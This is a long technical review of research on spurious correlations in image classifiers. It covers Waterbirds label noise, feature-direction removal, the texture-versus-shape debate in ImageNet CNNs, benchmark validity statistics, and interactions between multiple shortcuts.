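With no flipped labels, training on Waterbirds made the refitted network 1.8 points more accurate than the untouched pretrained one. Training already lowered accuracy with 6% of labels flipped, and with 10% flipped, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 87.6%. Training changed from helpful to harmful at close to 5% flipped labels, as the theory predicts. On Dominoes, the effect of training ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12.

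The comparison of noise levels fits CelebA less well. Ye and colleagues removed images until gender disagreed with hair colour 6% of the time, but training still helped by half a point with 10% of the labels flipped. The comparison is therefore only a rough guide for real networks, which can keep many more features than the single mixture in the calculation.

In the standard Waterbirds dataset, the type of bird probably still predicts the label better than the background does. The landbirds that Alavi found mislabelled as waterbirds make up about 1.5% of all images, while the background doesn't match the label in 5%.

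To protect useful features, Ye and colleagues fix the main principal components of the pretrained features as a quarter of the new feature list and train the rest as usual. With 10% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, this raised the refitted network's score from 87.6% to 92.4%. Freezing the whole pretrained backbone did slightly better, at 93.1%, but freezing only part was slightly better on average across all noise levels.

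### Trying to remove the background as one direction

If the features encode both bird and background, one could remove the background from the features instead of refitting the head. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing a single direction is enough. It used frozen features from three vision transformers: CLIP and SigLIP, trained on images paired with text, and DINOv2, trained on images alone.

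For a feature list h and a direction v of length one, they replace h with

h − (v · h)v,

which removes the projection onto v. They find v in several ways. One is a linear support vector machine, which places a flat boundary between two sets of examples with the widest possible margin. The direction at right angles to this boundary is v.

The directions depend heavily on the choice of examples. When Zaigrajew and colleagues sampled the contrasting images at random, the directions lined up with the type of bird, because landbirds usually appear on land and waterbirds on water. They therefore found a "land" direction by comparing landbirds on land with landbirds on water, and a "water" direction by comparing waterbirds on the two backgrounds.

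Every Waterbirds background is either land or water, so if the features encoded the background along one direction, the land and water directions would be exact opposites. Removing either would then make the other useless for telling land from water. The table shows the results of testing this with the support vector machine. AUC is again the chance of ranking a random image with the property above one without it, and the second column is calculated from the share of AUC that remained. Each cell gives land first, then water.

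| Backbone | AUC | AUC after removing the other direction | Change in bird accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.94, 0.84 | 5.6, 4.7 |
| DINOv2 | 0.97, 0.94 | 0.95, 0.88 | 2.6, 1.0 |
| SigLIP | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.94, 0.78 | 11.6, 2.5 |

A single direction is enough to detect the background, but removing one of the two directions leaves much of the background information readable along the other. The two directions were far from exact opposites, especially in DINOv2, where their cosine was −0.33 instead of −1. Some of this deviation may be estimation error, since the training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land.

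The last column shows how much a bird classifier's accuracy changes on images without the removed background, such as birds on water when "land" is removed. Zaigrajew and colleagues call this change collateral damage, and ideally it would be zero. They report only its absolute size in their main results, and no Waterbirds entry is negative, so some of the changes may be improvements. An improvement would make sense for "land", because 78% of the test birds on water are landbirds, which a classifier should recognise more easily once it stops using the background.

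Even a real loss of accuracy wouldn't prove that the removal had destroyed information about the bird. The projection sets the background component to zero, which may be an unusual value for these features, and the classifier kept its old weights. Fitting a new classifier after the removal would show whether the bird could still be identified from the remaining features.

Other ways of finding v changed the bird classifier's answers less. One of them, AurA, weights each feature by how well it detects the background on its own. With SigLIP, removing AurA's directions changed accuracy by only 1.1 and 0.2 points. But removing one AurA direction didn't reduce the other's ability to detect the background, so accuracy may have changed little because most of the background information remained.

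Zaigrajew and colleagues consider Waterbirds a low-quality dataset for this purpose and report its results only in an appendix. Holstege and colleagues remove several background directions and then fit a new classifier, which better tests whether information about the bird remains. Their method's higher worst-group accuracy suggests that much of it does, at least in a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds.

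## Testing whether ImageNet classifiers rely on texture or shape

In Waterbirds, the bird rather than the background defines the class. Texture and shape are harder to rank this way because both belong to the object, as an elephant's wrinkled grey skin and trunk do. To test which cue ImageNet classifiers use, researchers have either shown them images whose texture and shape indicate different classes or removed one cue at a time. The two kinds of test have led to opposite conclusions about the same type of network.

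### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, began by showing silhouettes and line drawings to people and to convolutional neural networks (CNNs). The networks did much worse than the people, but perhaps only because their training included no such pictures. The researchers therefore made *cue-conflict images*, which look more like photographs and combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

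The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 everyday categories such as cat, car and elephant. All four networks in the study classified every picture correctly. For animals, the texture pictures were close-ups of skin or fur. For most man-made objects, they showed many of the same object together, such as bottles side by side. The researchers then used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the local patterns of another, to produce 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. The two categories were the same in 80 of these, leaving 1,200 images in which shape and texture conflicted.

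Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The *shape bias* is

shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

The shape bias was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% (VGG-16) to 42.9% (AlexNet). Another group of people, told to ignore the shapes and name the textures, still had a substantial shape bias.

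### Answers that match neither cue

Suppose a network names the shape's category for 150 of the 1,200 images, the texture's category for 530, and some other category for 520. Its shape bias is 150/680, or 22.1%. A network with 15 shape answers, 53 texture answers and 1,132 others has the same score, although it recognised almost nothing. If the first network's texture answers fell from 530 to 150, its shape bias would rise to 50% without any improvement in recognising shapes.

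In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) let CNNs choose from all the ImageNet classes instead of the 16 categories. On average, the networks named the shape correctly for 4% of the images and the texture for 21%, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither.

Kim and colleagues also asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in these images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture 42%. Some of the human preference for shape may therefore arise because people could not recognise some of the textures.

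### Training on painted images

To find out whether the preference for texture comes from the architecture or the data, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The new images mostly keep the object's shape, but their texture no longer indicates the class. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs. The architecture was the same, so the preference must depend heavily on the training data.

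Another experiment suggests why ordinary ImageNet training leads to reliance on texture. BagNet-9 is a modified ResNet-50 that combines evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels but ignores how they are arranged. On ordinary ImageNet, the right class was among its top five predictions 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for a normal ResNet-50. When both were trained and tested on stylised images, BagNet-9 scored 10.0% and the normal network 79.0%. Small patches are evidently enough for much of ImageNet, so training on it does little to make a network learn an object's overall shape.

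However, a higher shape bias doesn't necessarily mean that a network recognises overall shapes. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of images that arrange the same 16 square patches differently to show different objects, such as a wolf and an elephant. A pair counts as correct only if the network recognises both images, so the network has to use the arrangement of the patches. Training on stylised images raised shape bias a lot but had little or no effect on this score. Perhaps the networks learned to use contours within the patches, which stylisation preserves, without learning much about how the parts fit together.

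### The case against forced conflicts

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the conflict images favoured texture for the networks and shape for the people. They make three objections to the way the test was built:

- **The textures contain shapes.** Style transfer also carried over colours and pieces of contour. A "chair texture" can include recognisable parts of chairs.
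- **The textures cover the whole image.** They fill the background as well as the object, and a CNN adds up evidence from every position.
- **The icons showed outlines.** People who were unsure may have picked the icon whose outline matched the picture.

A control experiment in the original paper gives some support to the second objection. When Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to the outline of an object and left the background white, the networks' texture bias was less pronounced. The third objection can't fully explain the human results, because people also found it hard to name the textures when told to.

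Burgert and colleagues also object more broadly that a network may favor a cue in cue-conflict images because that cue is more conspicuous there, even if the network could do without it in ordinary photographs. They therefore propose measuring how much accuracy a network loses when a cue is weakened and no conflicting cue is present.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

They use a different operation for each cue:

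- **Global shape:** cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffle the nine pieces.
- **Local shape:** do the same with a 6 by 6 grid. On an image 224 pixels wide, each piece is about 37 pixels wide, so this breaks up parts of objects as well as whole objects.
- **Texture:** apply a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces but keeps most edges sharp.
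- **Colour:** convert the image to greyscale.

The test set has 50 ImageNet photographs in each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a pretrained ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. Twenty people saw each photograph once, either unaltered or with one cue suppressed. The display times matched those in the 2018 experiment, but people chose from written names instead of icons and could also answer "not clear". A network's answer counted as correct only if the right category received more than half of the total probability.

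The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. ViT is a standard vision transformer, and the CLIP row uses only CLIP's image encoder.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
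| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost 72% of its accuracy when images were cut into 36 pieces, but only about 20% when texture was smoothed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. Of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 88% lost more accuracy when local shape was suppressed than when texture was.

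With newer training, the same architecture lost only 38% of its accuracy when local shape was suppressed. ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN, did slightly better, and CLIP came closest to people. But EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 lost more than three quarters of their accuracy, so a newer design alone is not enough to reduce the loss.

The conclusion depends partly on where local shape ends and texture begins. The basic ResNet-50 lost slightly less accuracy when images were divided into only nine pieces than when their texture was smoothed, so these results do not show that it relies mainly on the outline of the whole object. A network that recognises objects by parts such as bottle necks and chair legs would count as relying on local shape in the suppression test, but it could count as biased towards texture in the conflict test, because a texture made of many bottles contains many bottle necks. Burgert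 and colleagues suggest that the 2018 result may have reflected reliance on local shape.

### Medical and satellite images

Suppression doesn't require pairs of conflicting classes, so Burgert and colleagues could also apply it to images with no obvious outline to swap. They trained ResNet-50s from random weights on five medical and five satellite datasets, and compared them with networks that classify ordinary photographs. Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that 0 means chance and 1 means accuracy on the unaltered images.

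Medical networks depended more on colour. Converting the images to greyscale substantially lowered accuracy on most of the medical datasets, but not on the chest X-rays, which were already grey. Smoothing had a moderate effect on tissue and blood-cell images but little effect on skin and retina images. Satellite networks were the most sensitive to smoothing, which makes sense for classes such as farmland and residential areas, and were also sensitive to the loss of colour. In both domains, shuffling pieces of the image did less harm than with ordinary photographs.

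For satellite images, starting from ImageNet weights reduced the loss from suppressing texture or colour by up to 20%. The cues a network relies on therefore depend on its earlier training as well as on the task.

These comparisons between domains are more reliable than the comparison of shape with texture, because they apply the same operation to every dataset. They still don't isolate which features the network relies on, since one operation can remove more useful information from one kind of image than from another. Greyscale conversion, for example, removes a stain's colour from an image of a tissue sample but removes little that helps identify a car.

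### Why the two designs can disagree

A conflict test measures which cue a network follows when texture and shape suggest different classes, while a suppression test measures how much accuracy it loses when a cue is removed. Even a very simple network can follow texture in every conflict and lose no accuracy without it. Suppose texture adds 5 points to the score of the class it suggests, and shape adds 4. The network chooses the texture class in every conflict, so its shape bias is 0%. Suppose also that clutter in ordinary photographs adds 3 points to some wrong class. The right class still scores 4 without texture and 5 without shape, so removing either cue alone doesn't reduce accuracy.

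If the clutter gave 4.5 points instead, the network would fail without the texture but not without the shape. The loss therefore depends on how hard the images are, and the 800 test photographs were mostly easy for a ResNet-50. On the full ImageNet task, which also has many more classes to confuse, a network kept on average 62% of its accuracy after texture suppression, compared with 80% in the table.

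Unequal suppression can even reverse the ranking. Burgert and colleagues checked their operations with measures of fine detail (for texture) and of edges (for shape), both set to 1 for the original image. At nearly the same settings as in the main test, the bilateral filter left 0.52 of the texture and 0.80 of the shape. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left all of the texture and 0.18 of the shape. If the points shrank in the same proportions, the example network would have

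The total is 0.52 × 5 + 0.80 × 4 = 5.8 points after filtering and 1.00 × 5 + 0.18 × 4 = 5.7 points after shuffling.

Shuffling does slightly more damage, so the network seems to rely more on shape even though it gives texture more weight. By the same calculation, any network that weights texture up to about 1.3 times as heavily as shape would also seem to rely more on shape. Real evidence doesn't shrink by such neat amounts, and this effect alone probably doesn't explain a gap as large as 28% versus 80%.

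### Unfamiliar images again

Shuffling also adds a grid of sharp lines where unrelated pieces meet. Burgert and colleagues cap the texture measure at 1, so it cannot register these lines. They tested the effect of the lines separately by copying only the borders from a shuffled image onto the original. The table gives the percentage of accuracy kept.

| Network | 4 by 4, lines only | 4 by 4, shuffled | 8 by 8, lines only | 8 by 8, shuffled |
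|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80.9 | 54.8 | 54.0 | 6.9 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87.0 | 83.7 | 55.4 | 34.4 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95.7 | 85.9 | 91.1 | 34.7 |

Burgert and colleagues correctly conclude that the lines alone do not explain the results, but the lines can still reduce accuracy substantially. With an 8 by 8 grid, they reduce the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by 46%, about half of the loss from shuffling. For the ResNet-50 with modern training, they account for about two thirds of the loss. Some of this is a real effect of shape, since the lines interrupt contours, but the 72% loss in the main result is clearly not a pure measure of reliance on local shape.

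Familiarity may also explain part of the benefit of modern training. CutMix, a common training method, pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, so networks trained with it have seen images with abrupt borders. According to the training settings Burgert and colleagues compiled, four of their eight CNNs used CutMix. Those four kept 44% to 65% of their accuracy under local shape suppression, while the other four kept 22% to 42%. The two groups also differ in other ways, but the networks trained with CutMix may have learned to cope with pasted rectangles without relying less on local shape. Burgert and colleagues list such similarities between training and testing as a limitation.

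Smoothing an image to suppress texture can also remove edges. Geirhos and colleagues found that their stylised-trained network was more robust than the ordinary one to almost every distortion they tried, but less robust to blurring. They suggest that stylised training made the network depend on sharp edges. A test based on blurring would therefore seem to show that the stylised-trained network, with a shape bias of 81%, relies more on texture than the ordinary one, with 22%. The bilateral filter is preferable to ordinary blurring because it preserves edges better, but it still removed about a fifth of the measured shape.

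### A reply that reverses the ranking

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to compare the two kinds of suppression at equal damage. They describe each image by a fixed set of hand-designed features, without using a neural network. Then they compute J, the spread between the categories' averages divided by the spread within categories. The damage done by an operation is

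1 − J(altered images) / J(original images).

For example, if J falls from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly, and applied each at many strengths. At equal damage, all five CNNs they tested kept less accuracy under blur than under distortion. They conclude that CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, at least under these operations.

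Much of the reversal seems to come from the new operations rather than the matching. Before any matching, at the settings Jiang and colleagues chose as representative, their ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. Four of the five CNNs kept more accuracy under distortion than under blur. Distortion left an average of 0.12 on the two edge measures and shuffling left 0.18, yet shuffling had reduced the accuracy of the basic ResNet-50 to 28%. The two ResNet-50s may have been trained differently, but the edge measures are evidently a poor guide to how much usable shape remains.

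The new damage measure has weaknesses too. Its features record where each pattern lies, so moving part of an object may count as damage even if the object is still easy to recognise. Matching would then pair a strong blur with a distortion that does little harm, making texture look more important. The features are also tuned to the same 800 original images that set the baseline, which probably makes any alteration look more damaging than it is. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not make the operations identical or isolate shape and texture perfectly.

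### Measuring each cue separately

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used a conflict version of TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and found that standard networks still favoured texture, while networks trained with guidance from language shifted towards shape. But a network that follows texture can also encode shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that classifiers fitted to the internal values of several recent transformers could tell objects from their backgrounds just as well when the textures were random.

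Kim and colleagues show each cue alone, which avoids both conflict and suppression. Their 6,000 test images cover ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The shape images are white contours on black, and the texture images are rearranged patches from inside the object. A network scores 1 if it ranks the right class first among all the ImageNet classes, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

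An ordinary ResNet-50 had almost equal average scores for shape (0.563) and texture (0.568), although the same network had shown a texture preference of about 78% on the conflict images. The scores are close partly because Kim and colleagues chose classes with a distinctive shape or texture. The network can therefore use either cue alone, but these scores don't measure how much each contributes to recognising a cat in an ordinary photograph.

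Kim and colleagues also tested Burgert and colleagues' method on ResNet-50s whose training was meant to encourage the use of shape. The method showed a shift towards texture in networks trained on stylised or similar images, and no significant shift after two other kinds of training. Kim and colleagues count this against the method, but they assume that the training worked as intended, which the anagram results give reason to doubt. The network trained on stylised images is also weak to blurring, which suggests another explanation, that smoothing removes the sharp edges such networks use. Testing the methods on networks with a known reliance, such as those Shah and colleagues trained on planted features, would avoid having to assume what the networks rely on.

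## Whether results on Waterbirds carry over to other datasets

The conflict and suppression tests led to opposite conclusions about the same networks, and results also conflict across datasets built to measure reliance on spurious features. Bell and colleagues noticed this in the results of *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which compares 20 training methods on 12 datasets. DFR, which refits only the last layer, was the best method on Waterbirds but the second-worst on NICO++, a set of photographs of 60 kinds of objects, plants and animals in six contexts, such as grass, water and dim light.

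Across all the methods, worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated, so a method that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Even between Waterbirds and CelebA, the correlation was only mildly positive. Scores averaged 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, but their standard deviation was about six points on both, so the negative correlation isn't explained by one dataset having become too easy to distinguish the methods.

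### What a benchmark has to do

Bell and colleagues set three requirements for a benchmark that compares methods against spurious correlations:

- **Standard training fails.** Its accuracy has to differ between groups. They measure this by the standard deviation of the group accuracies.
- **Methods get different scores.** They measure this by the standard deviation of the methods' worst-group accuracies.
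- **Similar benchmarks agree.** Two datasets that pose the same problem should rank the methods in the same way.

To check whether results on Waterbirds agree with results on similar benchmarks, researchers need to know which benchmarks are similar. They can't judge this only by counting how often background and label go together. If they replaced every background in Waterbirds with noise, the background labels would still match the bird labels 95% of the time, but no network could use the backgrounds to classify the birds.

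Bell and colleagues therefore compare two networks, one from standard training and one whose training gives each image a weight inversely proportional to the size of its group. The second network has much less to gain from the background. They call their statistic K, but the letter B avoids confusion with the number of classes:

B = ln [P(worst group's labels | reweighted network) / P(worst group's labels | standard network)]

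Suppose the worst group consists of two waterbirds on land. The standard network assigns "waterbird" probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 for the two images, whose product is 0.02. The reweighted network assigns 0.8 and 0.5, whose product is 0.4. The ratio is 20, so B is 3.0 in total, or 1.5 per image.

The published values are presumably averages per image, although the formula doesn't divide by the number of images. Waterbirds has a B of 1.32, and if that were a total over the 642 test images of waterbirds on land, the two networks would hardly differ. If it is an average, the reweighted network typically gives the correct label a probability 3.7 times as high as the other network does.

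B behaved as intended on altered versions of Waterbirds. It rose when the background matched the bird more often or when noise obscured the bird, and it fell when noise obscured the background.

For the third requirement, Bell and colleagues correlate the methods' scores on one benchmark with their scores on each of the others, then fit a line to show how the correlation changes as the difference in B grows. The last column of the table gives the drop in correlation per unit of difference. They call this drop convergent validity, and it should be large.

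| Benchmark | B | Spread across groups (points) | Spread across methods (points) | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
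| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.14 | – | – |

### Why some benchmarks fail

Waterbirds meets all three requirements, while ImageNetBG meets none. ImageNetBG uses photographs from ImageNet-9, but this version has no background labels, so its groups are the nine classes. Its failure to meet the requirements therefore doesn't show that networks ignore the backgrounds in these photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds and showed that networks don't ignore them.

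The negative B for NICO++ means that reweighting made the network less confident in the correct labels of the worst group. Yang and colleagues list 62,657 training images for the dataset's 360 combinations of class and context, some of which have no images. Reweighting can't help a group with no images, and it can make a network memorise the few images in a very small group. NICO++ therefore mostly tests whether a network can recognise objects in rare or unseen contexts. DFR may do badly there because it needs balanced groups, and the validation set has only about 24 images per group on average.

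Chance may also affect the NICO++ ranking. Bell and colleagues list three worst-group accuracies from their own runs, 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%, which match 15/45, 16/45 and 17/45. The worst group probably has so few test images that one or two can change a method's rank.

Bell and colleagues made a control dataset, Animals vs. Plants, in which the supposed shortcut is whether a photograph comes from Asia or Europe. A linear classifier could not tell the continent from a ResNet-50's features, yet B is 0.22. The groups are as unequal in size as in Waterbirds, so values of B this small may reflect unequal group sizes and not a shortcut. B is no higher for MetaShift, where the spurious feature is an indoor or outdoor scene, yet Bell and colleagues do not reject that dataset.

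They also built Citybirds, which pastes the Waterbirds birds onto urban and rural scenes and keeps the group sizes. It matches Waterbirds on both B and convergent validity, so the result doesn't depend on the particular scenery. But the two datasets use the same birds and were made the same way, so this is weak evidence that results on Waterbirds carry over to ordinary photographs. Including Citybirds probably also raises the convergent validity of Waterbirds, since two such similar benchmarks should agree closely.

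### How far to trust the statistic

B requires group labels, so nobody can calculate it for an unknown shortcut. It also depends on the base network, here an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50. A stronger network such as ConvNeXt Large does better on the worst group after standard training, so reweighting has less room to help and B would probably be lower.

Confident errors also have a large effect on B. In the two-bird example, lowering the standard network's second probability from 0.1 to 0.001 raises B from 1.5 to 3.8 per image without changing any predicted label. B was stable across training choices, however. Its values across benchmarks correlated above 0.9 with those obtained with other learning rates and batch sizes, and at 0.97 with those obtained with group DRO instead of reweighting.

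Convergent validity rests on less evidence. There are only 11 benchmarks, so each line is fitted to at most ten points. Bell and colleagues warn that values of B from different base networks are not comparable, but they also report convergent validity for two text datasets. Each can be compared with only one other text dataset, and a line can't be fitted to one point, so the reported values must combine results from text and image networks.

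### Which methods hold up

Four methods combined high typical worst-group accuracy with little variation between benchmarks: group DRO, ReSample (which draws images from each group equally often), ReWeight (which gives small groups more weight) and CRT (another way of retraining the last layer). DFR was not among them, and in the new runs it wasn't the best method on Waterbirds either. LISA came first there, with 87.0%.

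For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues suggest calculating B and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as new, and on five of them no alternative did better. On average, the methods chosen this way beat group DRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, by only 0.35 points. They did half a point worse than using ReSample on every dataset, mainly because the chosen method scored 72.3% on MetaShift, while ReSample scored 80.0%. ReSample had the best average over the benchmarks Bell and colleagues considered valid, so discarding the invalid ones seems more useful than matching B.

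Alavi has since compared several methods on five benchmarks, using a ResNet-50 without tuning for individual methods. UrbanCars has two shortcuts. In Spawrious, the spurious feature is the location. Each class has one usual training location in the one-to-one version and two in the many-to-many version. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Training | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
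|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 55.1 | 34.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 80.6 | 71.2 | 49.8 | 53.7 | 26.6 |
| Group DRO | 86.3 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 80.1 | 40.2 |
| DFR | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 71.9 | 44.1 |

The four methods rank in the same order on Waterbirds, UrbanCars and CelebA, but not on Spawrious. The size of the improvement carries over less well. Just Train Twice gains 6.5 points over standard training on Waterbirds, 51 on UrbanCars and 5 on CelebA.

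### Images with more than one shortcut

Waterbirds also has only one deliberate shortcut, while ordinary photographs can contain many. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) reported in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another.

Each UrbanCars image shows a car and a second object pasted onto a background. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the car in 95% of training images, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 90.25% of the images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

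Worst-group accuracy usually measures accuracy only when both cues are wrong. Li and colleagues therefore compare accuracy on images like the training set with accuracy when the background, the object or both are wrong. The table gives these differences, in percentage points, for Alavi's reconstruction of UrbanCars. The last two columns give the percentage of answers that changed when Alavi replaced only the background or only the object.

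| Training | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong | Changed by new background | Changed by new object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 | 22.9 | 18.0 |
| Just Train Twice | −1.2 | −16.4 | −16.5 | 14.6 | 13.7 |
| Group DRO | −6.8 | −4.3 | −10.7 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| DFR | −4.8 | −3.4 | −3.6 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Both cues randomised | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Just Train Twice shows the pattern that Li and colleagues describe. It nearly closes the background gap but widens the object gap from 10.1 to 16.4 points. The wider gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model relies more on the object, since replacing the object changed fewer answers than before, 13.7% instead of 18.0%. As in the voting model, the gap can widen because a matching background no longer helps. The object gap also varied a lot between the three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points.

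Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the validation photographs of cartons do. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons by 40 percentage points but lowered its accuracy over all classes from 76.1% to 49.4%.

Only part of the 26.7-point drop in accuracy comes from the watermark's link with cartons, since the average probability of "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. The watermark also covers the centre of the image, where the object usually is, which may explain much of the rest.

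Training on stylised images, which discourages the use of texture, gave mixed results. Adding the watermark raised that model's accuracy on carton images by 52 points, compared with 40 for the ordinary ResNet-50. But the average probability of "carton" over all images rose by 4.9 points, compared with 7.6 for the ordinary ResNet-50. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the difference between 40 and 52 points is only six images.

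### How much the bird, background and watermark count

The watermarked version of Waterbirds allows a more direct measurement of each cue's strength. Alavi made the images from separate layers, so each cue can change while everything else stays the same. The strength of a cue is the average change in the difference between the two logits when the cue switches from one class to the other. For a ResNet-50 with standard training, the strength was 9.3 for the bird, 4.4 for the background and 2.6 for the watermark.

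The bird therefore has a larger effect than both shortcuts combined. The watermark's effect depended partly on how visible Alavi chose to make it, since a fainter version had a strength of only 1.2.

The strength of each cue also varies widely between images. If each cue adds half its average strength to the class it supports, the correct class leads by (9.3 − 4.4 − 2.6) / 2 = 1.15 when both shortcuts favor the wrong class. If every image had these average strengths, the network would make no mistakes on such images, but its accuracy on them was 66.5%. The mistakes come from images in which the bird has less influence than average or the shortcuts have more.

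*MiMu* (2025) describes the interactions between shortcuts as unknown and suggests that a weak shortcut might reduce reliance on a strong one. In an experiment with four planted shortcuts, Alavi found that their effects nearly add up. Summing the effects of changing one shortcut at a time, measured on each image, predicted accuracy with several wrong shortcuts to within one percentage point on average.

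### Correcting only some of the shortcuts

Alavi corrects for a shortcut by randomising it during training, as with the random backgrounds described earlier. The table shows accuracy in percent on Waterbirds with a watermark. The second row is calculated from the reported changes.

| Cues randomised in training | Neither wrong | Background wrong | Watermark wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
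| None | 99.6 | 91.9 | 97.3 | 66.5 |
| Background | 99.3 | 99.5 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Watermark | 99.2 | 86.2 | 99.5 | 85.8 |
| Both | 98.3 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.3 |

Correcting for one shortcut makes the network less accurate on images where only the other shortcut is misleading, but much more accurate where both are. Alavi proves that this holds more generally in a linear model, where each cue has a weight of ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)) and ρ is how often the cue matches the label in training. A background that matches 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, and a watermark that matches 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20. If the bird matches 99% of the time, its weight is 4.60, which is more than either shortcut's weight but less than their sum, 5.14. If either shortcut is removed, the bird always determines the prediction.

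Correcting the background somewhat strengthened the remaining shortcut, the watermark. Across five runs, the effect of editing the watermark grew by 9% to 25%. Alavi treats this as further evidence of the Whac-A-Mole effect. But in the run with detailed figures, the effect of swapping the bird grew by 33% and that of the watermark by only 9%, so the watermark mattered less relative to the bird than before. Accuracy on images with a wrong watermark seems to have fallen mainly because the classifier no longer got help from a matching background.

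Correcting only some shortcuts works much less well when the core feature is weak. Alavi added four shortcuts to CIFAR-10 pictures of cats and dogs and trained networks from random weights. Average worst-group accuracy was 0.0% with no shortcuts corrected, 0.1% with one, 0.7% with two, 6.3% with three and 70.9% with all four. With eight shortcuts, correcting four lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points on images where only uncorrected shortcuts pointed to the wrong class.

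A correction also requires identifying the shortcuts. In one version of Alavi's method, language models compare descriptions of images that are hard for the network with descriptions of easy ones, then suggest what to edit. On Waterbirds with a watermark, this version reached a worst-group accuracy of 98.0% when it could choose from exact tools for changing the background and the watermark, but 78.9% when an image generator made the edits. On CelebA, generated edits brought no improvement. Across the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14% to 43% of the accepted generated edits changed the type of background.

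### Describing a classifier by one shortcut

With standard training, a wrong background lowers accuracy about four times as much when the watermark is also wrong. When images contain several shortcuts, it is therefore incomplete to say that a network relies on the background, because any measure of reliance on one cue depends on how the others were set during the test.

Testing one cue at a time can miss a shortcut. In the images with eight shortcuts, changing one rarely changed the predicted label, because the other seven still supported that label. A test that counted changed labels found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a test that measured changes in the logits found all eight.

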